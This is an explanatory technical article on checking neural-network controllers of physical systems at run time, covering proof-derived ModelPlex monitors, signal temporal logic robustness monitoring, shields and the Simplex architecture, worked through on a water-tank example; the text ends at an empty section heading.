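# Checking neural controllers at run time: proof-derived monitors, temporal-logic monitors, shields and Simplex

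## What does it mean to check a neural controller's output while it runs?

A neural controller is a trained neural network that steers a physical system. It takes measurements of the system's state and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a valve setting. Engineers train such networks for drones, road vehicles and walking robots, often because they perform better than control laws written by hand. But engineers usually cannot show that the network will never choose a dangerous action. One answer is to leave the network unchanged and add a small, trusted program that checks its behaviour during operation and steps in when something is wrong. Control engineers call this run-time assurance, and computer scientists call closely related ideas runtime monitoring, runtime enforcement and shielding.

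Four ways of building the trusted program each have their own literature: monitors that a theorem prover derives from a safety proof (ModelPlex), monitors for requirements written in signal temporal logic, shields computed from automata, and the switching logic of the Simplex architecture. All four apply to the same setting and share much of their vocabulary.

### The control loop

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the physical system and its surroundings; for a car, the plant includes the road and the traffic. In each control cycle, sensors measure the plant's state, the network maps the measurement to an action, and actuators carry out the action. The plant then moves according to its physics until the next measurement. This is called a closed loop because each action influences what the sensors measure next. Small errors can grow in such a loop, because a slightly wrong action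 may move the plant into a state that the training data hardly covered, where the network's next action may be worse.

The computer acts at separate instants, while the water or vehicle it controls moves continuously. A hybrid system combines such discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. Much of the difficulty in checking a controller comes from the time between decisions, when the physical system keeps moving and nothing corrects it.

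*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) places the checker as a filter between the controller and the plant. The filter receives the controller's proposed action and the current state, then sends an action to the plant. The action it sends must keep the plant safe and, as far as safety allows, stay close to the proposed one. Some checks in the four families are weaker and only raise an alarm.

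### A water tank

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) illustrate *ModelPlex* with a water tank, an example simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres. One pipe leads in and one leads out, each carrying at most 1 litre a second, and the controller chooses the net flow f, between −1 and +1 litres a second. The water level changes at exactly the rate f. Mitsch and Platzer note that this is an idealisation, since in a real tank the level affects the flow and the pipes add disturbances. The controller acts at intervals that may vary but never exceed 2 seconds. The level must stay between 0 and 10 litres.

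Now suppose that the level is 9 and the network proposes f = +1. The water reaches the brim after 1 second. If the next control cycle comes after the full 2 seconds, a litre too much has gone in. If it comes after half a second, the network could still reverse the flow before anything spills. But the design guarantees only that the gap never exceeds 2 seconds, so a check must assume the longest gap to guarantee anything. At the moment of the decision nothing has gone wrong yet, because a level of 9 is within bounds.

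### Why testing and proof fall short

Each test run follows one path through a continuum of possible states, and safety-critical systems have to meet very strict requirements. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, developers have to show that the safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would need more than 100,000 years to reach that total. Retraining the network also produces a different controller, so the old test results no longer apply.

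Proof would close this gap, and researchers have pursued two kinds. The first kind covers the network alone and shows that, for every input in some region, the output stays within certain limits. These tools can handle large networks because they compute their bounds in parallel on graphics processors. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, notes in its review of the field that a proof about the network alone cannot establish that the whole loop stays safe over time. For the tank, a proof that the network's output always lies between −1 and +1 would be correct but would not show whether the tank can spill. For such a tool to be useful, someone first has to work out from the physics which outputs are harmless at each level.

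The second kind of proof covers the control loop formed by the network and plant. The tool starts with a set of possible initial states and computes the set of states the system can reach after each control cycle, checking that none is dangerous. The exact set is too complicated to compute, so the tool uses a simpler, slightly larger set that contains it. These overestimates compound over time, which is why such tools give guarantees only for a limited number of cycles.

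A recent comparison shows how limited verification tools still are. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran their new tool and five others on twelve problems from the 2025 edition of an annual verification competition. The problems have 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The new tool solved ten and the runner-up eight, but "solved" includes four problems whose requirement does not in fact hold and for which the tools only computed the reachable states. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 variables, or a spacecraft docking problem with only 4. The comparison also used discrete-time models of the controlled systems, so even a successful result applies to an approximation of the physics. The tools are improving fast (on one vehicle problem the new tool took 79 seconds where an older one needed four and a half hours), but Akinwande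 and colleagues still call scalability "the central obstacle".

Verifying neural controllers is hard partly for theoretical reasons. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) cites a result that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron. Asymptotic stability means roughly that a system settles back to its resting point after a disturbance. Because the problem is NP-hard, nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every case. Stability is a different property from safety, and tools may still work well on ordinary cases. But a team would be unwise to assume that verification will eventually be able to handle whatever network it trains.

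Checking a controller at run time is easier than verifying it in advance, because the check judges only one action in one state at a time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the check also does not depend on how the controller works inside, so verifying the check gets no harder when the network grows, and the verification stays valid after retraining. They also warn that the check adds to confidence in the controller but does not replace it, since a network that constantly proposed dangerous actions would leave the trusted program in control most of the time.

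### Invariants, fallbacks and permissiveness

A check has to consider whether the plant can stay in a permitted state, as well as whether it is in one now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car satisfies the requirement because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent a crash.

Suppose the car is d metres from the wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second. Stopping takes at least v²/2 metres, so the car can avoid the wall exactly when v² ≤ 2d. If this inequality holds at the start, and the controller brakes fully whenever the two sides become equal, the inequality remains true until the car stops.

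A condition of this kind, which holds at the start and which every control cycle preserves, is an invariant. One argument about a single cycle, made for all states that satisfy the condition, covers any number of cycles, because each ends in a state where the next may begin. A tool that computes sets of states forward in time has to do new work for every step. However, somebody has to find the invariant, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for doing so do not generally scale to complex systems with many state variables.

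For the tank, "the level is between 0 and 10" can serve as the invariant, because at any such level the controller can set f = 0, and in this model the level then stops changing immediately. If the valves took several seconds to close, the tank would behave more like the car. At some levels below 10, the current flow would push the level past 10 before the valves closed.

When a check rejects an action, the plant still needs one, so another action or controller, called the fallback, takes over. In earlier work on runtime enforcement for ordinary programs, one method halted the program at a violation, and another held actions back until they had turned out to be safe. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) rules out both methods for systems that must respond at every step without delay. The fallback for a ground vehicle may be to stop at the roadside. A fixed-wing aircraft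 cannot stop in mid-air, so it may need to fly a circle that is safe for as long as necessary.

A case from Hobbs and colleagues shows a fallback taking over from a human pilot, whose role a neural network might fill in another system. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

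The system also left the pilot in command until a collision was close. A version that took over in every steep dive might have saved him too, but it would have been useless for combat training. A check's permissiveness is how many of the safe actions it lets through. At level 9, a flow of +0.2 is safe because it raises the tank to at most 9.4 litres before the next cycle, but a rule against any inflow when the tank holds more than 8 litres would block it. A check that rejected everything would also be safe, but it would leave the tank permanently on its fallback. Bloem and colleagues ask for "minimum interference", arguing that the original design has useful behaviour that nobody wrote into the safety requirements. A neural network also has such behaviour, and its skill is the reason for using it.

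### Detecting a violation and preventing one

Detecting that a system has broken a requirement takes different machinery from preventing it from doing so. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a tool for detection and states that, once runtime verification finds a violation, a separate recovery mechanism has to bring the system back to safe operation. On the tank, a float switch at the 10-litre mark would detect an overflow reliably, but only when the water is already at the brim. A lower switch would leave time to act. How much lower it must be depends on the inflow and the longest gap between control cycles, so the designer still has to reason about the plant.

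Checks also differ in what they look at. Some compare observed behaviour with a requirement, which may be a simple bound on the water level or a rule that involves time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. To check that rule, the program must remember when the valve opened, but it can treat the whole system as a black box and needs no theory of how water flows.

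Other checks determine whether a proposed action may go through, given the current state. Any harm would come later, so such a check needs a model of the plant to predict it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when there is nothing abnormal to detect. They argue that the model can be coarse, provided that it errs on the side of caution.

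The choice between checking the requirement and checking the action depends largely on how far one trusts the model of the plant. A check on the action comes early enough to prevent harm, provided the plant behaves as the model predicts, but without a fallback it can only raise an early alarm. Checking the requirement remains meaningful even when the plant departs from the model, though the verdict may come too late to help.

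### Where the four methods come from

None of the four approaches was originally developed for neural networks. Simplex is the oldest. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let factories and defence systems replace control software and hardware during operation, even if the new part contained errors. The usual safeguard, in which several identical computers vote on each output, makes upgrades difficult because a new version has no effect if it runs on a minority of the machines, and a faulty one brings the system down if it runs on the majority. Sha restated the idea in 2001 as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem, as Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it.

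Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements with time bounds on real-valued signals, dates from 2004 and comes from chip design. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, describes how engineers simulate circuits with both digital and analog parts and then inspect the results with hand-written scripts. A simulation can take days to cover a few nanoseconds. Their monitors check each simulated signal against a formal requirement automatically. Maler and Ničković do not claim that these checks guarantee the circuit is correct in general.

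Engineers can use differential dynamic logic, a logic for stating and proving what hybrid systems can do, to prove that a model of a car or a tank is safe. The proof applies to the real machine only so far as the machine behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex therefore uses monitors that test during operation whether the model still fits. If it does, the safety proof carries over to the current run. A theorem prover constructs the monitors along with a proof that they are correct.

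Bloem and colleagues first proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify and for circuit blocks whose outside suppliers do not provide the source code. A shield enforces a few critical properties from outside the design. For example, it can ensure that two crossing roads never have green at once, however complex the traffic light controller is. Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. There the shield must also work during training, when the program is still trying actions whose consequences it has not yet learned.

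## How does a safety proof about a hybrid system yield a run-time check?

The check for the water tank is that the inflow must not fill the remaining room before the next control cycle, which is easy to work out by hand. The limit for a car or a train depends on speeds, braking forces and reaction times, and a mistake in it would defeat the purpose of a trusted program. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, therefore derives the check with a theorem prover. It starts from a model of the whole system and a proof that the model is safe, both written in differential dynamic logic (dL).

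### The tank as a hybrid program

dL describes a system in a small programming language whose instructions include "follow this differential equation". A description in this language is a hybrid program. The tank's controller takes two instructions:

f := ∗ ; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

Here x is the water level, m the capacity and ε the longest gap between control cycles. The instruction f := ∗ sets the flow f to an arbitrary real number. The question mark introduces a test, and any run that fails it is discarded. Together the two instructions permit every flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, the flow that would fill the remaining room in time ε.

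The plant comes next:

t := 0 ; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The level changes at the rate f, while t is a stopwatch that starts from zero in each cycle. The conditions after the "&" sign must hold throughout the motion ("∧" means "and"). Time can therefore run for at most ε seconds, but it may stop sooner, which allows for cycles of varying length. The condition x ≥ 0 records the physical fact that a tank cannot hold less than no water. With ctrl for the controller's two instructions and plant for the line above, the whole model is the following program, in which the star repeats the cycle any number of times:

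( ctrl ; plant )∗

The test encodes the engineer's safety reasoning. Mitsch and Platzer begin with −1 ≤ f ≤ 1, which reflects only what the pipes can carry, and then replace the upper limit with (10 − x)/2 because a full tank must not receive any inflow. Dropping the limit of 1 makes no difference to the real tank, because its pipes cannot carry more than that. Up to level 8, (10 − x)/2 is at least 1, so every flow the pipes can deliver passes. Above level 8, it is less than 1, so the test rejects some flows that the pipes could deliver.

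A controller model that permits a range of actions in this way is called a control envelope. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) recommends making envelopes as broad as safety allows, because a single proof then covers every controller that stays inside the envelope. A controller that never takes more than half the permitted inflow fits the tank's envelope. So does one that runs more often than every ε seconds, but not one that runs less often. A neural network may compute its flow in any way, as long as the result is a permitted value.

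### What the proof establishes

Two constructions in dL express what a hybrid program can do. Writing α for a program and P for a condition, the formula [α]P is true if P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. Safety is a statement about every run. With "tank" standing for one cycle of the program above, the theorem is:

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [tank∗](0 ≤ x ≤ m)

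If the level starts within bounds, it stays within bounds for any number of cycles and any sequence of permitted flows. The proof is by induction, using the tank's invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and the only substantial step is to show that one cycle preserves it. After t seconds the level is x + f·t. If f is positive, then f·t is at most ((m − x)/ε)·ε = m − x, because t never exceeds ε, so the level cannot pass m. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise.

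The test does not enforce the lower bound, so the controller may choose f = −1 when the tank is empty. The proof still goes through because the plant model rules out negative levels, so in the model no time can pass under that choice. In a real tank the outlet would run dry. This is harmless if overflow is the only danger, but an engineer who wanted to protect a pump from running dry would have to state that requirement and change the test, for example by also requiring f ≥ −x/ε.

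Since m and ε are symbols, the theorem holds for every tank size and every maximum gap. Mitsch and Platzer list 38 proof steps for the tank. The proof for a ground robot that avoids obstacles needed 3,350.

### From a statement about runs to plain arithmetic

The theorem is about a hybrid program, but the neural network controlling the real tank is a different program. Before applying the theorem to the real tank, someone has to check that the tank's actual behaviour is among the runs the theorem covers.

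Checking the safety condition would be too late, as with the float switch at the brim. Mitsch and Platzer point out that checking the invariant is also too late, and for the tank the two conditions are identical. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), they stress that suspending the program, which may be enough in ordinary software, does not help here because nobody can reverse time and try another action.

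ModelPlex therefore switches from "every run" to "at least one run". Let x, f and t be the values at one observation and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ the values at the next. The formula

⟨tank∗⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

is true exactly when some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. In principle this is already the right check. In practice a computer cannot evaluate it quickly, because it contains a loop, an unrestricted choice and a differential equation. The prover therefore looks for a formula in plain arithmetic that implies it, and does this work before the system goes into operation.

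The prover derives the monitor by trying to prove the formula for all values of the variables. This proof cannot succeed, because the model does not allow a transition between every pair of states. But each proof step removes one programming construct from the formula, until only arithmetic conditions remain. The prover discards the conditions that are always true, and the rest, which depend on the actual measurements, form the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of driving rules for autonomous cars, describes the run-time check as finishing the proof with concrete measurements.

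For the tank the steps are these:

1. **The loop.** If a single cycle can lead from the old state to the new one, then so can the repeated program. The prover drops the repetition and keeps one cycle.
2. **The choice of flow.** "Some run picks a suitable f" becomes "there is an f", and the test adds the condition −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. **The differential equation.** With a constant flow, the level after T seconds is x + f·T. The formula now requires some duration T for which the level stays at or above zero and the stopwatch at or below ε at every moment.
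4. **The unknown values.** The formula also contains the equations f = f⁺ and T = t⁺, so the prover replaces the unknown flow and duration with the recorded ones.
5. **The phrase "at every moment".** A procedure called quantifier elimination removes it. The level follows a straight line, so it stays at or above zero if it does so at both ends.

The result is the following formula:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0

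If the level was 9, the controller chose 0.5 and the next measurement, 2 seconds later, is 10, all the conditions hold. If the measurement is 10.1, the equation in the middle fails, because more water has arrived than the model predicts. If the controller next runs only after 2.5 seconds, the time condition fails, whatever the level.

A person could have written this formula by reading through the program, but Mitsch and Platzer show two mistakes that person might have made. Someone who reads t := 0 might write the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the stopwatch keeps running after the reset. They might also check that the level is non-negative at the end of a cycle but forget to check it at the beginning. The proof rules exclude both mistakes.

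Dropping the loop errs on the safe side by making the monitor somewhat stricter than the original formula. If one observation goes missing and the monitor compares two states 4 seconds apart, it raises an alarm even if two ordinary cycles explain the change.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always construct the monitors for any model that has no nested loops and whose differential equations have solutions expressible in real arithmetic, as long as any disturbance is constant and additive. Quantifier elimination can be extremely slow, with a running time that grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, but it happens offline. At run time the computer only substitutes numbers into the finished formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. Rounding could still produce a wrong verdict, so Mitsch and Platzer represent each value by a small interval certain to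 contain it. A flow exactly at the limit may then fail the check, which again errs towards caution.

### Three monitors at two points in the cycle

The formula above is the model monitor. It checks a whole cycle, so it can give a result only when the cycle is over. By then a bad command would already have moved the water, so ModelPlex also derives two monitors that check a command before it reaches the valves. The controller monitor uses only the controller part of the program, ctrl, and leaves out the differential equation. The prediction monitor also accounts for how the plant might move after the command.

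In the table, Υ⁺ means "the variables have their recorded new values", H is the plant's conditions (for the tank, x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε), and J is the invariant. The program plant_δ runs the plant with a bounded disturbance δ for at most ε seconds.

| Monitor | Formula | States it compares | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | ⟨ctrl ; plant⟩ Υ⁺ | The previous measurement and the current one | At the start of a cycle, before the controller |
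| Controller monitor | ⟨ctrl⟩ (Υ⁺ ∧ H) | The state just before and just after the controller's decision | After the controller, before the actuators |
| Prediction monitor | ⟨ctrl⟩ (Υ⁺ ∧ H ∧ [plant_δ] J) | The same pair, together with every state the disturbed plant could reach by the next cycle | After the controller, before the actuators |

For the tank, the core of the controller monitor is the envelope's test applied to the proposed flow f⁺: −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε. At level 9 the upper limit is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5. The monitor rejects the network's proposal of +1 but would accept +0.5, which brings the level to exactly 10 if the gap lasts the full 2 seconds. It would also accept +0.2, which a blanket ban on inflow above level 8 would block. Any flow above 0.5 could overflow the tank within the longest gap, so for this tank the monitor rejects no flow that is certain to be safe, though it does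 reject some that would have been harmless because the next cycle came early.

The controller monitor treats the network as a black box. It takes the old values from the measured state and the new ones from the network's output, then checks whether the formula is true. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a simple car whose controller sets the velocity v directly and must keep the position p positive. With control cycles at most T seconds apart, ModelPlex produces the condition p + T·v⁺ > 0 and also requires that the controller leave the position unchanged and reset the clock. A person might leave out conditions like these last two because they seem too obvious.

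The model monitor detects when the physics no longer matches the model. It compares measurements because physics has no source code to inspect, as Platzer explains in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*. If an inlet valve sticks open, the tank can fill too fast even when all the network's commands are acceptable. The controller monitor cannot detect this, but the model monitor does at the next measurement. According to Mitsch and Platzer, frequent alarms from the model monitor are a sign that the model needs revising. The controller monitor is still needed, because the model monitor alone would detect a dangerous command one cycle late.

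Even the combination leaves a gap, since a departure from the model may cause harm before the next measurement. The prediction monitor closes this gap by accepting a command only if the invariant still holds under every disturbance up to δ. For the tank, this lowers the permitted inflow by δ. The monitor's formula uses both constructions of dL, "some run" for the controller's decision and "every run" for the plant's possible behavior afterward.

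When a monitor's check fails, a fallback takes over and can use the safe actions in the verified envelope. The *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this use with the Simplex architecture, but notes that each ModelPlex monitor comes with a proof and checks the whole model as well as the control decisions. Mitsch and Platzer's correctness theorems state precisely what a satisfied monitor guarantees.

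### What the prover could synthesise

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) tested whether a prover could do all this without human help, using two prototypes. One ran in KeYmaera 3, an older theorem prover for dL, and relied on the commercial program Mathematica to simplify the results. The other ran in its successor KeYmaera X, which has a small core of trusted code that every proof step must pass through. They tried the prototypes on the tank and on systems from earlier verification projects: adaptive cruise control, a speed limit controller for cars, the European train control system and the obstacle-avoiding robot.

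The table gives the size of each controller monitor as the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula. The times are for the faster of two KeYmaera X procedures, run on a laptop. They are apparently in seconds, the unit that Mitsch and Platzer use in their 2018 study.

| System | Steps in the safety proof | Monitor size, KeYmaera 3 | Monitor size, KeYmaera X | Synthesis time, KeYmaera X |
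|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 20 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 84 | 78 | 3.3 |
| Robot | 3,350 | 121 | 108 | 23.4 |
| Speed limit | 410 | 2,452 | 163 | 2.1 |
| Train control | 193 | 153 | not reported | not reported |

KeYmaera X constructed its monitors fully automatically. A formula of 163 operators is tiny next to a neural network, so the check adds almost nothing to the computing time of a control cycle. The older prototype split its proof into many branches and collected nearly the same conditions on each, so its speed limit monitor grew to 2,452 operators. It also relied on Mathematica's unverified simplification, so the prover had to check the simplified monitor again. For cruise control, that check took more than 1,000 units of time, while the synthesis took 12.7. KeYmaera X simplifies within the proof, so it needs no second check.

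These results are mostly about controller monitors, which are easier to produce because they leave out the differential equation. KeYmaera X could therefore produce one for the robot, even though the robot's equations of motion have no solution in a form the prover can use. A model monitor has to account for the motion, and in 2016 KeYmaera X could produce only one, for the tank, with 58 operators. It did not yet support differential inequalities (which describe disturbances) or arbitrary differential equations in "some run" formulas, so it produced no prediction monitors.

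KeYmaera 3 went further, but it needed a lot of manual work. Its model monitors had 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for the speed limit. One route to the cruise control monitor took 133 proof steps, 98 of them by hand. The study's only prediction monitor was for the tank. At that stage, ModelPlex was practical for checking a controller's commands, but using it to check the physics against the model was laborious outside simple examples.

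### What has improved since

The 2018 study closed much of this gap. Mitsch and Platzer used KeYmaera X to synthesise model monitors for the tank, train control, road traffic, the robot and an aircraft collision-avoidance protocol. The tank's monitor shrank from 58 operators to 19, the same number as in the formula derived above. They also extended the models to cover imperfect actuators and sensors.

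Sensor error makes the check harder to compute. The monitor has only the measured level, so it must determine whether some true level close enough to the measurement is consistent with the model. This condition contains a quantifier ("there is some true level"), which the prover has to eliminate offline. Mitsch and Platzer first split the formula into smaller cases, because elimination on the whole formula was often too slow. Sensor error still makes the monitors much larger. The tank's monitor has 100 operators, and the one for road traffic grows from 197 to 877. These formulas remain quick to evaluate, so the extra computation is mainly in the synthesis.

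Another open problem in 2016 was turning the formula into running code without a programmer or an ordinary compiler introducing errors. Prebet and colleagues describe how the tool VeriPhy now generates the code with a proof that it is correct, including its machine arithmetic.

*RDFdL* (2026), which connects dL to a standard format for data on the web, reports that KeYmaera X supports safety formulas well but still handles statements that some run reaches a given state less well. The paper rephrases such statements as ones about every run. This weakness affects ModelPlex less, because ModelPlex considers a single cycle and may leave its proof unfinished. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) identifies a class of reachability statements that stay true under infinitesimal disturbances. An exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ is not robust in this sense, so the theory probably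 suits monitors with a tolerance better than the idealised tank.

### The work left to people

Automatic synthesis begins only after someone has written the model and proved it safe. For the tank this takes a few lines. Prebet and colleagues modelled a car with a neural controller and one other car on a single straight lane. Even this model needs symbols for the length of the cars, the speed limit, the longest reaction time, the strongest possible braking and the weakest braking the controlled car can count on. It must also prevent a braking car from rolling backwards once it has stopped. The modeller then has to find conditions under which accelerating is safe. Their proof holds for all values of the symbols, so other projects can reuse it for different cars. Tools can compute envelopes automatically for some kinds of model, but a person still has to describe the physics.

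*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) shows what this work involves for software in real use. Autoware is an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, and Ishii examined the component that makes the vehicle follow a planned path. This component is a conventional controller, not a neural network, but a monitor would treat both the same way. A faithful model contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, so Ishii adapted an existing model of a ground robot that describes the next target point as seen from the vehicle. This model replaces the steering and speed calculations with a control envelope, which allows any curvature and acceleration within limits.

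Proofs for the robot model already existed, but they relied on proof procedures that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer include, so Ishii redid them from scratch. He also wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach, and had to modify Autoware to publish the data the monitor needs. A proof in dL therefore needs maintenance separate from the controller's.

The monitor then ran on recordings of 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators. Ishii divided the drives into short stretches, each ending where the vehicle should reach a target point, and counted a target as reached if the vehicle came within 0.2 metres of it at a speed within 0.8 metres per second of the planned one. In the simpler simulator, 84% of the stretches satisfied every condition of the model and reached the target. In the more realistic one, 77% did. No stretch that satisfied all the conditions missed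 its target, as the proof implies. But about a tenth of the stretches in each simulator did not meet the model's starting conditions, so the proof did not apply to them. The monitor checked the drives only after they had ended, and Ishii leaves using it to intervene during driving to future work.

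## What does a signal temporal logic monitor compute, and does its warning come in time?

A ModelPlex monitor takes its condition from a verified model, so someone has to describe the physics first. A monitor for signal temporal logic (STL) needs only a requirement and a recording of what the system did. It computes the recording's robustness, a number that measures how far the system was from breaking the requirement, or how badly the system broke it.

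### Formulas and their robustness

The simplest STL formula compares a measured quantity with a threshold, such as x ≤ 10, where x is the tank's level. Larger formulas join smaller ones with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", or apply one of three time operators. G[a,b] φ ("always") requires φ to hold at every moment between a and b seconds from now. F[a,b] φ ("eventually") requires φ to hold at some moment in that window. φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") requires ψ to hold at some moment in the window and φ to hold at every moment before that.

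STL originally gave only a yes or a no. Later researchers added the number, which follows these rules:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 10 − x(t) |
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
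| φ U[a,b] ψ | For each moment in the window, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the result is the largest of these |

A positive result means that the formula holds and a negative one that it fails.

Suppose the tank's level, measured every 2 seconds, reads 6, 7.6, 9, 8.4 and 8 litres. The requirement that it stay at or below 10 litres for these 8 seconds is

G[0,8] (x ≤ 10)

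The margins below the limit are 4, 2.4, 1, 1.6 and 2. The smallest is 1, so the robustness is +1.

A timed response formula takes a little more work. Say that whenever the level exceeds 8.5 litres, it must be back at 8.2 or less within 4 seconds. Applied to the first 4 seconds, the rule reads

G[0,4] (x > 8.5 → F[0,4] (x ≤ 8.2))

The arrow means "implies", and "A implies B" is equivalent to "not A, or B". The value at each moment is therefore the larger of 8.5 − x and the largest value of 8.2 − x over the next 4 seconds. This gives 2.5 at 0 seconds and 0.9 at 2 seconds, because the level is still low. At 4 seconds the level is 9, so 8.5 − x is −0.5. From then on, 8.2 − x takes the values −0.8, −0.2 and 0.2, so the value at 4 seconds is 0.2. The robustness of the whole formula is the smallest of 2.5, 0.9 and 0.2, which is +0.2. If the last reading had been 8.4 instead of 8, the robustness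 would have been −0.2.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) works through an "until" formula on four samples. The formula requires a signal to stay at or above 0 until it is below 10 at some moment between 4 and 9 seconds from the start. The samples are 3 at the start, 11 after 5 seconds, −2 after 7 and −3 after 10. Only the readings at 5 and 7 seconds fall in the window. The reading at 5 seconds gives −1, because 11 is 1 above the threshold of 10. The reading at 7 seconds gives 3, the smaller of 12 (its distance below the threshold) and 3 (the lowest earlier value). The robustness is the larger of −1 and 3, which is +3.

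In effect, robustness measures the smallest change that would flip the verdict, and sometimes that change is irrelevant. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a grant signal to reach 3 within 5 seconds of a request signal reaching 3. In one recording, the request exceeds its threshold by 1 and the grant falls short by 2. The robustness is −1, because a request weaker by 1 would not have triggered the rule. RTAMT, their library for turning STL formulas into monitors, can also hold the inputs fixed, which gives −2. Robustness is also hard to interpret when a formula limits both a level and a temperature, because it compares litres with degrees, so the engineer has to choose a sensible scale for each.

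Robustness falls gradually as behaviour gets worse, so an optimiser can search simulations for inputs that push it below zero. Yamaguchi and colleagues do this with a model of an aircraft's elevator controls. Some researchers also use robustness as a training reward.

### Monitoring an unfinished trace

While the system runs, the monitor has only the beginning of the recording. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single number with an interval that contains every robustness value the finished recording could still have. For each missing sample, the monitor uses the full range of values the signal might take, and it applies the rules in the table separately to the lower and upper ends. Whatever happens next, the formula will hold if the whole interval lies above zero and fail if it lies below zero.

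For the tank, let x range from 0 to 12, where values above 10 count water that has gone over the brim. As the five readings arrive, the intervals for the two example formulas develop as follows:

| Time (s) | Level | "Always at most 10 litres" | Timed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 to 4 | −3.5 to 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | −2 to 2.4 | −3.5 to 8.2 |
| 4 | 9 | −2 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 6 | 8.4 | −2 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
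| 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.2 |

To avoid recomputing everything at each reading, the algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues breaks the formula into a tree of parts and works out the times at which each part matters. In the response formula, the condition x > 8.5 matters only from 0 to 4 seconds, but x ≤ 8.2 matters up to 8 seconds, because the last deadline starts at 4 and runs for another 4. The algorithm keeps an interval for each part at each of its times. When a new reading arrives, it replaces an unknown entry at the bottom of the tree with an exact value, then updates the parts above that depend on it.

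Finding the smallest or largest value in a moving time window takes the most computation, so the algorithm discards values that can no longer affect the result. When the margin of 1 arrives after 4 and 2.4, the algorithm can discard the two older margins, because they are larger and will leave the window sooner, so neither can be the minimum again. For a simple "always" rule with no end time, the monitor needs to store only the lowest margin so far.

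The interval never widens as readings come in, so after a first violation it may not show a recovery or a new violation. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a vehicle that must always stay below a speed of 10. It breaks the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the upper end of the interval has dropped to −5. The vehicle slows to a legal speed at 35 and breaks the limit again between 40 and 45, but the interval does not change. If a neural controller resumed control after a fallback, its monitor would likewise still be reporting the old violation. Some earlier monitors restart at chosen points. Zhang and colleagues instead determine at each moment whether the current reading contributes to a violation, and how far it is from doing so. This separates the two violations and shows the recovery between them.

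### Tools and running cost

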